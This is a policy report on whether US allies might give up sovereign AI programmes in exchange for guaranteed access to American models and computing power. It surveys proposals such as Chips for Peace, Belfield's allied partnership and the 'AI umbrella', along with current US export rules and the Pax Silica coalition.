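# Guaranteed access to American AI and computing power in place of allied national AI

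## What would an ally give up, and what would it receive?

Guaranteed access is a proposed bargain between the United States and its allies over artificial intelligence (AI). An ally would give up trying to build its own leading AI systems, and the United States would promise it lasting use of American models, American computing power, or both. This promise, called an access guarantee, most closely resembles the nuclear umbrella, under which the United States promises to defend states that have no nuclear weapons.

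The idea would become pressing if governments ever agreed to limit how many AI chips the world's factories may make. No government has publicly adopted such a limit. Its advocates are mainly people who want to slow AI development because they fear it could end in catastrophe. A limit tight enough to slow the big American companies would slow a smaller country's programme much more.

### Models, chips and compute

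Current AI models are huge sets of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training finds good values for the weights. Computers run text, images or code through the model, measure the error and adjust the weights, repeating this for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, doesn't change the weights. Each answer costs little, but the total cost grows with the number of users. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a model without having trained it, which is why access could replace a national model. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, and in 2026 most of them are American.

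Both jobs need AI chips, processors built for this kind of arithmetic, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Compute is the computing power these chips supply, counted in chips, chip-hours or single operations. For example, a consortium under SK Telecom trained a model called A.X K1 for the South Korean government's national AI project. The main training run took about 73 days on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, according to the index of national projects in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. SK Telecom then published the weights, making A.X K1 an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

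A developer does not need to own its chips. The research group Epoch AI notes in *AI Chip Owners* that most frontier developers use chips that belong to someone else, typically a cloud company.

No country makes AI chips alone. American firms, above all Nvidia, design them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates the logic dies, which do the calculating. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) estimates that TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. The memory packed beside those dies comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, which together hold 95 percent of global supply, according to CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the lithography machines that print the circuits, and Japan leads in ultra-pure materials and other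 critical machinery. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, a Spanish analysis of American chip diplomacy, counts more than 50 points along the chain where a single region has over 65 percent of the world market.

Most of the factories that a limit on chip output would cover are outside American jurisdiction. The United States can put pressure on their owners. Its Foreign Direct Product Rule covers foreign goods made with American technology, and ASML and the Korean memory makers have already given up business in China under American pressure. But counting every chip that leaves a Taiwanese or Korean plant requires inspectors, and they need the host government's permission to be there for as long as the limit lasts.

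### How a cap could end a national programme

An output cap is an agreed limit on how many AI chips the world's factories may make in a given period. Nobody has tried one, but the 2026 chip shortage gives a rough idea of what one would do. CNAS found in May that chip production had become the tightest constraint on the growth of AI computing. TSMC and the memory makers had invested cautiously in 2023 and 2024, and a new TSMC plant takes two to four years to build, so supply could not keep up with rising demand.

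Renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, although ageing chips normally get cheaper. Some memory prices rose by more than 600 percent in 2025.

For a rich ally, allocation is a harder problem than price, because long contracts had locked up so much capacity that some of it was unavailable at any price. Customers had booked TSMC's newest process through 2028, and the company reportedly turned down requests for more from Nvidia and Broadcom. When regulatory uncertainty stalled Nvidia's H200 sales to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved the factory capacity to its next generation of chips, for which OpenAI, Google and other American firms had confirmed orders. Factory capacity went to buyers that could commit early and in bulk. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of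 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. A ministry that buys a few thousand chips every few years has low priority compared with buyers of that size.

The shortage has not stopped governments from starting national AI programmes. They launched 41 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024, as CNAS reported in *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), and four in five concerned infrastructure such as data centres. Some of these have been announced but not built, but the number is still evidence against the view that scarcity alone will end national AI.

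A legal cap would be worse than the shortage in two respects. High prices are now drawing investment into new plants that would ease the shortage, but a cap would still limit supply after they opened. AI chip designers have also been able to outbid phone and laptop makers for factory space. The four largest designers used only about 11 percent of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. A cap on AI chips would stop them from getting more chips this way. A national programme under a cap would decline gradually, because its installed chips would work for a few years and then need replacements it could not get.

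Allies would not necessarily have to give up their national AI programmes. Governments that can agree on a total could also agree on each country's share, and a reserved quota would let an ally keep a modest programme. Exchanging a national programme for guaranteed access is meant for allies that have no quota, or one too small to matter.

### The nearest thing to a text

The most detailed draft rule on chip production is Article VI of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft is an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Under Article VI, a new International Superintelligence Agency would monitor production from the fabrication of memory and logic through testing, packaging and assembly, then track each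 chip through sale and transfer until it is installed in a declared facility. The article sets no cap on production, which would have to halt only at plants that the agency cannot monitor or is not yet monitoring, and could resume once monitoring is in place.

Under the article, there is also a presumption that sales of AI chips between member states will be approved. There is no such presumption for sales of chipmaking equipment between members, and the agency would first weigh the risk that the buyer diverts the machines or leaves the treaty. Sales of chips or equipment to non-members are presumed denied. So a member could expect to buy chips but could not count on being allowed to build a chip industry.

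The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations and requires prior notice and approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility open to inspection. The draft also restricts research into better AI chips. South Korea's A.X K1 has 33 billion active weights and was trained on roughly 10 trillion word fragments. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per word fragment, its training took about 2 × 10^24 operations, twice the ceiling. Under this draft, South Korea could own the chips but would not be allowed to repeat that run.

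American companies would face the same ceiling, which would change the value of an access guarantee because an ally would be getting models that had largely stopped improving. Under an output cap with no limit on training, the best American models would keep improving, though more slowly, and an ally without access would keep falling further behind.

The notes on Article VI at *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* consider a total ban on new AI chips as a fallback in case monitoring proves infeasible. The drafters preferred to let production continue because the chips have large benefits in permitted uses. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, made the same choice in a later version and acknowledged its drawback. A country that broke the agreement while chips were plentiful might build a dangerous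 system quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more if the world had scrapped its chips and chip plants. A cap on chip output would fall between a ban and continued production, and nobody has yet drafted one in comparable detail.

### Sovereign AI

What the ally would surrender goes by the name of sovereign AI. Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, used the term for a policy under which a government wants domestic actors, rather than foreign ones, to build, run and control the country's AI models, computing infrastructure and data. Pablo Chavez, a technology policy specialist at CNAS, has tracked these efforts since, and in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) he lists six pressures behind them:

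- keeping sensitive data under domestic jurisdiction, out of reach of foreign legal orders
- keeping critical AI services going through disruptions
- security, compliance and oversight under national law
- economic development and domestic skills
- less dependence on a single supplier
- preserving national languages and culture

An access guarantee directly meets only the need for continuity. It could worsen dependence on a single supplier, and whether it helps with data and oversight depends on where the model runs.

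Chavez counted roughly 40 government-backed AI projects in about 30 countries in 2024 and nearly 130 in more than 50 countries by January 2026. By mid-2026, the CNAS index listed 184 projects in 67 countries.

Much of this sovereignty is limited, because Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the index and every national model trained from scratch lags far behind the frontier. A typical ally would therefore give up little current capability, but it would lose control over the systems it has and the chance of better ones later. Some allies have more at stake. South Korea and Taiwan are among the few places with working programmes in compute, models and data, and Japan and the United Arab Emirates account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed public investment. Three of the four partners whose factories a cap would have to cover are therefore also among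 those most committed to building national AI.

### Four things that could be guaranteed

"Access" can mean at least four things. An ally could receive chips to install at home, or time on chips that someone else owns. It could also receive the use of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers and answers queries sent over the internet, or a copy of a model's weights. These differ most in who can take them back. The speeds of withdrawal given below are inferences from how each arrangement works, since few have been tested.

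| Promised | Who can withdraw it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The US government, by refusing export licences; a producing country, by holding back its part | New deliveries stop at once; installed chips run for a few more years |
| Rented compute | The cloud company, or a government with authority over it | Hours to days |
| Use of a hosted model | The developer, or the US government by order | Minutes to hours |
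| A copy of the weights | Nobody, once the ally holds the copy; the developer can withhold later versions | The copy keeps working but falls behind |

Access to chips is the slowest to withdraw because an export control, the legal power to forbid or license a sale abroad, applies only to chips that have not yet shipped. CNAS recommends location verification for exported chips to counter smuggling, and Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chip that govern its use. Either would help enforce a cap. A mechanism that can restrict a chip's use from outside would also let its controller limit the use of chips already in an ally's data centre, which could make withdrawal faster.

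An ally that rents compute can still train its own model, within whatever limits apply, and keep it. The data center's location matters less than it seems to. Chavez points out that the CLOUD Act, an American law on electronic evidence, lets a court compel a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever that data is stored. Encryption with keys that only the customer holds limits what the provider can hand over, but the provider could still close the account.

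A hosted model is the cheapest thing to offer and the easiest to cut off. Access can also be reduced without being cut off entirely. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, tightened its usage limits at peak hours in 2026 because it was short of compute. A guarantee that named a model but no volume would not prevent such a reduction. Governments abroad worry more about a deliberate cut. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026, the main foreign reaction was alarm at an American "kill switch", according to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

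A copy of the weights is the only one of the four that an ally would keep after a complete break with Washington. Chavez made a similar point in 2024 about open models, which reduce the harm to a country that loses its foreign suppliers. For a frontier model, a copy of the weights is also what an American government would find hardest to grant, since it could neither recall the copy nor be sure that nobody would steal it. And weights are useless without chips. Under an output cap, an ally with a copy of the best American model but no chip allocation would still have to rent machines, which their owner could switch off.

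## Who has proposed to pay for restraint with access?

Writers on AI policy have been proposing versions of this exchange since at least 2024. Those discussed here would offer access to get other countries to accept safety rules, side with the democracies or simply buy American AI. None of them started from a cap on chip output. Some would ask the receiving country to give up only its most dangerous models, while others would ask it to give up its whole frontier programme.

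### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, spelled out the exchange most fully. O'Keefe, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, took the name from Atoms for Peace, Dwight Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations in December 1953. Eisenhower had used America's nuclear lead to promote peaceful uses of the technology while limiting its dangers, and O'Keefe wanted the United States and its democratic allies to do the same with AI. Members of his agreement would make three commitments:

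- to regulate frontier AI at home, under common standards that cover only catastrophic risks, such as help with engineering a pathogen
- to share the benefits of safe frontier AI, especially with members in the Global South
- to keep non-members from building or acquiring high-risk systems, mainly through export controls on chips and cloud computing

The second commitment gives members a reason to accept the other two. Members get something in return for the burden of regulation, and the export controls stop outsiders from undercutting them.

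The receiving state gives up less here than an ally would under an output cap. It could still train a frontier model that met the standards, and the agreement would not cover models without dangerous capabilities. In return, it could choose among subsidised access to frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, support for building domestic skills, and cash. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to lead the drafting of these terms, partly because some countries in the Global South feel that similar programmes at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have fallen short.

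An intergovernmental body would publish the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international regulator run their AI industries directly. Inspectors from the central body and evaluators from other member states would check compliance, and powerful members such as the United States would add intelligence work and diplomatic pressure. A state that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing frontier chips and software. This threat is serious because the United States and its allies contribute, according to O'Keefe, more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

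He also warns that a member might take the benefits and then defect, keeping the chips or model weights it had received. Hosted models and reserved computing time would avoid this, since the supplier can switch them off. But the recipient would need some assurance that the supplier could do so only after a breach, and O'Keefe offers little. He suggests that members adopt procedures to restrain their more powerful partners over export controls, but he does not extend the idea to the benefits themselves.

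O'Keefe counts Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands among the countries whose control of the chip supply chain lets the coalition exclude others. But the plan's benefits go mainly to poorer members, so *Chips for Peace* says little about compensating a country that makes chips and also wants its own AI.

O'Keefe raises the main objections himself. Nobody knows whether inspectors could verify compliance at a cost that members would accept. He points to early designs for hardware that could prove how a chip has been used, but concedes that they might fail against a well-resourced adversary. Expulsion will also lose much of its force if China succeeds in building an independent chip industry, so O'Keefe leaves open whether the agreement should admit countries that are not democracies.

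### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a similar trade in an essay of October 2024. He called for an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure a lead in AI and use it for military superiority. The coalition would offer a growing number of other countries a share of AI's benefits in exchange for supporting its strategy. In time, even its adversaries might find it better to stop competing and take the same offer. A country that accepted would mostly give up its freedom to side against the coalition. Amodei only sketched the strategy, and did not set out a voting rule or a penalty for a partner that changes its mind.

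Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, objected in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy would damage American national security, whatever one thinks of its ethics. He argues that a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human mental work, endangers the winner as well if nobody can control the result. Promising to share the benefits does not reduce that danger.

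The left-wing American magazine Current Affairs attacked the division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and argued that the present American government is itself dangerous. This matters to an ally deciding whether to rely on the coalition, because its access would depend on how American governments behave, and the ally's voters cannot choose those governments.

### A joint project under American control

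Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes four linked institutions, including a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its members would export large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that follow the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. A country that broke the safeguards would lose its supply until it complied again. Belfield thinks this would work because each generation of chips goes out of date within a few years, so chips are hard to stockpile and countries must keep buying new ones.

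He expects critics to call his agreement unfair, as they have called the NPT, because it divides countries into those allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. He answers that American export controls already shape the world market and have support from both parties in Washington. His agreement would at least give countries excluded by those controls a way to regain access.

The second institution is a public-private partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would jointly pay for frontier training. Belfield proposes pooling funds because of the cost. If the trends he saw in 2024 continued, a training run in 2030 might need tens of millions of H100-class chips and hundreds of billions of dollars. He compares the partnership to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies' contributions helped determine how early they got the aircraft and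 how much technology they got with it.

Users in participating countries could query the resulting model on the project's servers, or the project could transfer the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt the model and run it locally. Monitors would check that the licensee did not copy the weights or train dangerous abilities into the model. Belfield likens this to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations.

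The American government would make the partnership's decisions. Belfield expects Washington to reject consensus, majority voting and votes weighted by contribution, since each could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. Allies could negotiate terms before joining, raise concerns afterwards and leave if they were unhappy. The clusters would be in the United States, guarded by its security agencies, so an ally that left would probably leave behind machines it had helped pay for. Belfield sets no specific penalty for breaching the partnership's terms, but he suggests admitting only members of the Secure Chips Agreement.

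If the project went well, chip companies would sell it their newest chips first, and perhaps exclusively. National and private developers would face no ban, and could train smaller models or build on the project's models. Once the project had moved to the next generation of chips, it could pass the older ones to licensed bodies in member countries. Of the proposals here, this one comes closest to the situation under an output cap, because an ally's frontier programme would end for lack of chips and a shared model would replace it. Unlike a cap, Belfield's proposal would change who gets the chips without limiting how many are made.

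Belfield counts among the plan's main difficulties that the American government might refuse to share. He replies that it would then have to bear the whole cost, and that allies could put their money, chip factories, researchers and energy into a rival project. He doesn't rely much on this threat, because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence. The history he cites is also discouraging, since the United States denied Britain and Canada the bomb after the war even though both had contributed to the Manhattan Project.

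The fighter programme is also a mixed precedent. The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers* points out that America sold its allies the F-35 but kept the F-22 for itself. An AI partnership that followed this pattern would give allies a very good model but might still withhold the best one.

Belfield also considers the risk of espionage, which would grow with more members. He answers that the United States already shares secret intelligence and weapons technology with close allies, and that American control of the sites would contain the risk. That control may reassure Washington, but it leaves the allies with less say over what they have funded.

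### Access as an inducement

Other proposals involve no treaty or formal promise of restraint. CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States support useful AI applications abroad, and access to them, partly to reduce demand for "sovereign frontier compute". The hope is that a government whose hospitals and firms already have good AI tools will see less reason to build a giant cluster of its own. For the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, CNAS favoured continued cooperation on data centres, with safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States in AI compute. The receiving country promises nothing, so it would break no commitment by building its own cluster, but it also has no claim if it loses access to the applications.

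In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, sets out why and how middle powers should import frontier AI. It is a companion to a report he co-wrote on how Washington could promote such exports to its allies. The interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* describes a trade in which a middle power would build data centres quickly and offer American companies the capacity to run their models there. In return it would demand parity, meaning that any model on sale in the United States would also be on sale in its own market.

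Leicht proposes making these deals with the companies rather than through treaties with Washington, because a dispute over an unrelated matter could derail a treaty. Firms such as Nvidia and Anthropic would have a commercial reason to fight attempts to cut off their foreign customers. But they would still have to obey the US government. When Washington told Anthropic in June 2026 to block foreigners from its newest models, the company switched them off for everyone, according to the Straits Times commentary. A parity clause would not have helped, because the models were no longer on sale to Americans either.

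The June order also prompted an argument in Australia for bargaining over access. The United States Studies Centre, at the University of Sydney, argued that Australia should give up on training a frontier model and try to influence how the United States shares its models. It noted that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland had each invested billions in domestic AI without matching the leading American or Chinese models. Australia had already waited two months for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model restricted to trusted cybersecurity organisations.

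The Centre wants trusted allies to get priority. Failing that, it suggests tiered access, with the most powerful models going only to national security agencies or vetted organisations for defensive work. Australia's AI Safety Institute could help to test models, so that any block would rest on evidence others could check. Australia would put money into areas where it has more to offer, such as critical minerals, data centres and specialised training data. Washington would still decide, but the Centre argues that it should be generous because allies with good AI contribute more to collective defence.

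Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) accepts much of this reasoning, including the judgement that the next big advance in cyber capability will probably come from the United States or China. It adds that siding with either country does not guarantee access to its most advanced models. Kim (2026), in *Mythos Export Controls?*, reported that the June order had instead led other allied governments that relied heavily on American AI to see an urgent need for capabilities of their own.

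### The "AI umbrella"

In South Korea, the same events prompted a comparison with the Cold War that gives this kind of bargain a name, the "AI umbrella". Kwon Ji-eon (권지언), a correspondent for the news agency Newspim, used the phrase in a June 2026 article. Kwon wrote that observers were increasingly making the comparison, so the phrase may well be older.

In Kwon's account, the United States kept its nuclear weapons to itself during the Cold War but protected its allies, who aligned their politics, diplomacy and armed forces with Washington to keep that protection. Kwon argues that access to the most capable AI could come to work the same way. Countries with access would in effect be treated as trusted partners, and those without it would fall behind. Kwon concedes that AI creates wealth whereas nuclear weapons only destroy, and bases the comparison on the importance of both to national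 security.

In return for protection under this umbrella, a country would have to align itself with Washington, but Kwon does not suggest that it would have to abandon its own AI. Washington might tie access to cooperation on chip supply, data transfers, defence or policy towards China. Kwon compares this to countries standing in line with a dowry. Kwon also predicts that the June order will speed up national AI programmes, so fear of exclusion could lead to more of the independent development that an access guarantee is meant to replace.

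### What the proposals have in common

The table sets the proposals beside Kwon's prediction. Where it says "not specified", the proposal leaves the point open.

| Proposal | What the receiving country gives up | What it gets | Who decides | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Frontier AI that fails common safety standards | A choice of model access, computing capacity, local help or cash | Members agree standards and enforce them at home | Expulsion and loss of chips and software |
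| Entente (Amodei) | Freedom to side against the coalition | A share of AI's benefits | The coalition of democracies | Not specified |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Money and, later, its claim on the newest chips | A hosted model or a monitored copy of the weights | The US government, after consulting allies | Not specified |
| Access to applications (CNAS) | Nothing formally | AI applications | The US government and companies | Does not arise |
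| Compute for access (*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*) | Data-centre capacity | Every model on sale in the United States | The parties to each contract | Not specified |
| Priority access (United States Studies Centre) | A frontier model of its own | Early or tiered access | The US government, under allied lobbying | Not specified |
| AI umbrella (Kwon) | Some independence in foreign and technology policy | Access to the most capable models | The US government | Exclusion from those models |

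None of these proposals combines guaranteed access with a cap on chip production. O'Keefe, Amodei, Belfield and CNAS would all restrict who can buy chips, but no proposal limits how many chips factories make. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no such cap either, and Article VI does not promise access to American models. The link between a cap and guaranteed access is therefore an inference. It combines O'Keefe's idea that countries should get something for accepting limits with Belfield's idea that a shared model could replace national ones when the chips go elsewhere.

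A cap would make both ideas harder to carry out. Reserving computing capacity for an ally is easy when factories can make more chips, but under a cap every chip that serves the ally is one that an American customer cannot have, and the pressure to break the promise would grow with the shortage. A cap would also change the bargaining. Belfield observes that many international agreements on sharing benefits are deals, such as those that compensate countries of the Global South for their genetic resources. He leaves open what those countries could offer for AI. The chip-producing partners do have something to offer, since a cap could not work without their factories, and they could ask for more than the subsidised access O'Keefe had in mind for poorer members.

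They could also ask for a say in how the models develop, which none of these proposals guarantees to the countries receiving access. Uppsala University (2026) argues for a multinational partnership because members would both have access to its models and influence how they are developed, trained and controlled. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that "bridge powers", meaning capable countries other than the United States and China, could build competitive frontier models by pooling their compute. It finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries, although that includes people who have moved to the United States or China and would have to be persuaded to return.

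Leicht has made a similar case alongside his advice on imports. In his introduction to the interview, Tom Reed gives Leicht's estimate of the cost to a group of allied democracies, about $500 billion over four years. The *Blueprint* itself says that keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment than its members now plan. Under an output cap, money might not be enough. Members with chip quotas could pool them and perhaps still train a competitive model, but if their combined quotas were too small, they would have to buy access from someone else.

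## What does the United States promise its partners today?

None of the main American instruments on AI exports obliges Washington to keep supplying a partner. Since January 2025 the US government has issued rules on who may buy AI chips, started a programme to help American companies sell complete AI systems abroad, and signed two declarations with partner countries about protecting supply chains. An ally that had given up its own frontier programme would also need to know what it could keep using, for how long, and on what grounds Washington could end its access.

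Tseng (2026) explains in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* that the Trump administration began using "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order in September 2026. The American AI Exports Program is therefore now called the American SI Exports Program.

### The Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a single regulation meant to set how many AI chips most countries could buy. It required an American export licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, but eased the requirement for countries the administration trusted. It also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control.

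The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in the 18 top-tier countries, which included all four chip-producing partners (Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands), faced few limits. China and other countries under an American arms embargo were in the bottom tier and could expect refusal. Most of the world was in the middle tier, including Singapore, Israel, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. From 2025 to 2027, a middle-tier country could import chips with a combined "total processing performance", the US government's measure of computing power, of up to about 790 million units, or roughly 50,000 H100 chips.

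Small orders did not count towards the ceiling, and data-centre operators could apply for approved status to avoid it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes two kinds of approval. A "national" operator had a separate chip allocation for each country, while a "universal" one could build more widely but faced limits on where it placed its computing power.

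This was the closest the United States has come to a system of national chip shares, which an output cap would also need. But the shares were only upper limits. A middle-tier country had no claim to its 50,000 chips if Nvidia had already sold them elsewhere, and a top-tier country was allowed to buy chips but got no priority in the queue. In a shortage, Taiwan or Japan would have had to outbid the American cloud companies.

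On 12 May 2025, three days before companies had to comply with most of the framework, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, announced that it would rescind the framework and told its staff not to enforce it. The formal rescission came eighteen months later. Allies and American AI companies had objected to the framework, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that BIS complained of burdens on industry and of diplomatic tension with partners the framework had relegated to "second-tier" status.

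The four partners lost their top-tier status when the rule ended. This did them little harm, because the worldwide licence requirement ended with it. But a new administration had cancelled the whole arrangement by telling its officials to ignore it, and no ally had a right to be consulted.

### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration turned from rationing AI exports to promoting them. Executive Order 14320, which Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025, told the Commerce Department to set up a programme for "full-stack" exports, meaning chips, data systems, models, security and applications sold together. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* lists loans, guarantees and technical assistance among the forms of support. The guarantees are a form of export support and do not promise the buyer continued supply.

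In October 2025 the Department of Commerce (2025) asked companies how the programme should work. In March 2026 it announced two kinds of consortium (Department of Commerce, 2026). A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that can supply every layer and will sell to any approved customer. An "on-demand" consortium forms for one foreign deal and has to supply only the layers that deal needs.

Applications for pre-set consortia opened on 1 April. Each package had to contain five layers:

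- AI chips, servers and related infrastructure
- systems for moving and labelling data
- AI models
- security for the models and the systems around them
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or education

One company, called the anchor member, leads each consortium and submits its proposal. Foreign companies may join unless they are located in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, or have Chinese owners. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, the government presumes that a package is American enough if at least 51 percent of the value of its hardware layer is of US origin. That leaves room for Taiwanese logic dies and Korean memory, so firms in the chip-producing countries can earn money from the programme as suppliers.

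The secretary of commerce chooses the winning proposals after consulting the secretaries of state, war and energy and the White House science office. A proposal must name at least one target country or region, identify the foreign competition there and explain how the sale would serve American interests. Proposals are generally stronger when American involvement could sway a buyer who might otherwise choose Chinese technology. By that test, a country still considering Huawei is a better target than an ally already committed to American systems.

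US officials help a winning consortium with sales by presenting its package to foreign governments, and the consortium may also get priority in export-licence reviews and referrals to federal lenders. The law firm Pillsbury cites ExportAI, a financing initiative that the Export-Import Bank launched in May 2026, as an example. Even this help is conditional. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) says that a chosen package "may receive" the benefits, and officials still used the word "may" in July.

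Companies had submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the department named the first 33 consortia. Some companies lead several, so the list has only 19 anchor members, among them Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* notes that selection gives a consortium government support but no export contract. The department planned to open applications for on-demand deals on 30 November.

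Salesforce, an American business-software company, leads one of the 33 consortia. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that runs on Hyperforce, the company's cloud architecture on US infrastructure. The customer's AI agents use models from Salesforce and other developers. A government that chose this package would get a hosted service, which is the easiest kind of access to cut off. "Full-stack" describes how many layers the seller provides, and the buyer may control none of them.

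A foreign government has no formal part in the programme until it buys something. The benefits go to the seller, and the buyer has only the rights in its contract with that company. The White House also requires every package to comply with export controls. Priority in licence review could lead to a quicker refusal as well as a quicker approval. None of the listed benefits reserves chips for foreign customers, which is what an ally would most need under an output cap.

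Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) criticised the programme before the selections, arguing in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use it as economic statecraft rather than approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. The November list does little to address this concern, because Microsoft and IBM are already well known to foreign governments and Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If most of these sales would have happened without the programme, it has given the buyers little additional security.

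### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the State Department's coalition for securing the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed its founding declaration in December 2025 with representatives of Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the summit without signing, according to the South Korean broadcaster KBS World.

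The founding text comes close to a supply commitment. According to KBS World's summary, the signatories committed to ensuring stable supplies for the AI industry and to cooperating on semiconductors, data infrastructure and mineral refining. But the commitment is collective, and it covers what the industry needs, including South Korean memory chips and Japanese materials. It therefore applies at least as naturally to the partners' exports as to America's, and is hard to read as a promise that a ministry in Seoul can keep using an American model.

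VOA (2026) reports that the State Department wanted the initiative to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries. American officials mainly have China in mind. An ally that gave up its national AI in return for access to American AI and computing power would depend on the United States in the same way.

The Philippines joined the coalition in April 2026 as the 13th signatory, and by November India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were also taking part. Members do not receive a standard package of AI. In the Philippines, the main project is a proposed hub in Capas, north of Manila, which the science secretary expects to make semiconductors that support AI rather than house AI data centres. A senator has asked for a review of the country's participation, amid concerns about natural resources and the displacement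 of Indigenous peoples.

At the coalition's summit in June 2026, a senior American diplomat said that advanced chips and AI infrastructure must stay with trusted partners, as Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) reports. This limits who should have the technology but sets no amount that a trusted partner will get. Washington's order to Anthropic came the same month.

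Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom was the only European signatory, and at least three members of the coalition, including the Philippines, did not sign.

In the opening clauses of the text printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", along with innovation and resilient supply chains. Later, they reaffirm the founding declaration's point about protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". The declaration mostly concerns keeping technology away from hostile actors. An ally could quote the opening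 clause in a negotiation but could not use it to claim a shipment of chips.

The signatories also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five:

- policies that favour innovation
- use of AI in important sectors
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbors" and hubs for supply-chain security
- security and resilience of AI

The group on supply chains would be the obvious place to negotiate terms of access. Three days after the signing, WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) still described the groups as proposals. Participants had discussed what the groups could deliver in the next six months.

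Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that the coalition is meant to protect, but its place in the coalition has been ambiguous. In January 2026 Taiwanese and American officials signed statements on the Pax Silica Declaration and on economic security (Taipei Times, *Taiwan, US talk AI at high-level forum*, 2026), but this did not make Taiwan a full signatory. In March its vice president, Hsiao Bi-khim, was still calling for Taiwan to be included (Lin, *VP Hsiao highlights Taiwan-U.S. AI collaboration*, 2026). Taiwan attended the June summit as a non-signatory (TechNews, *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角*, 2026), and it was not among the ten in November.

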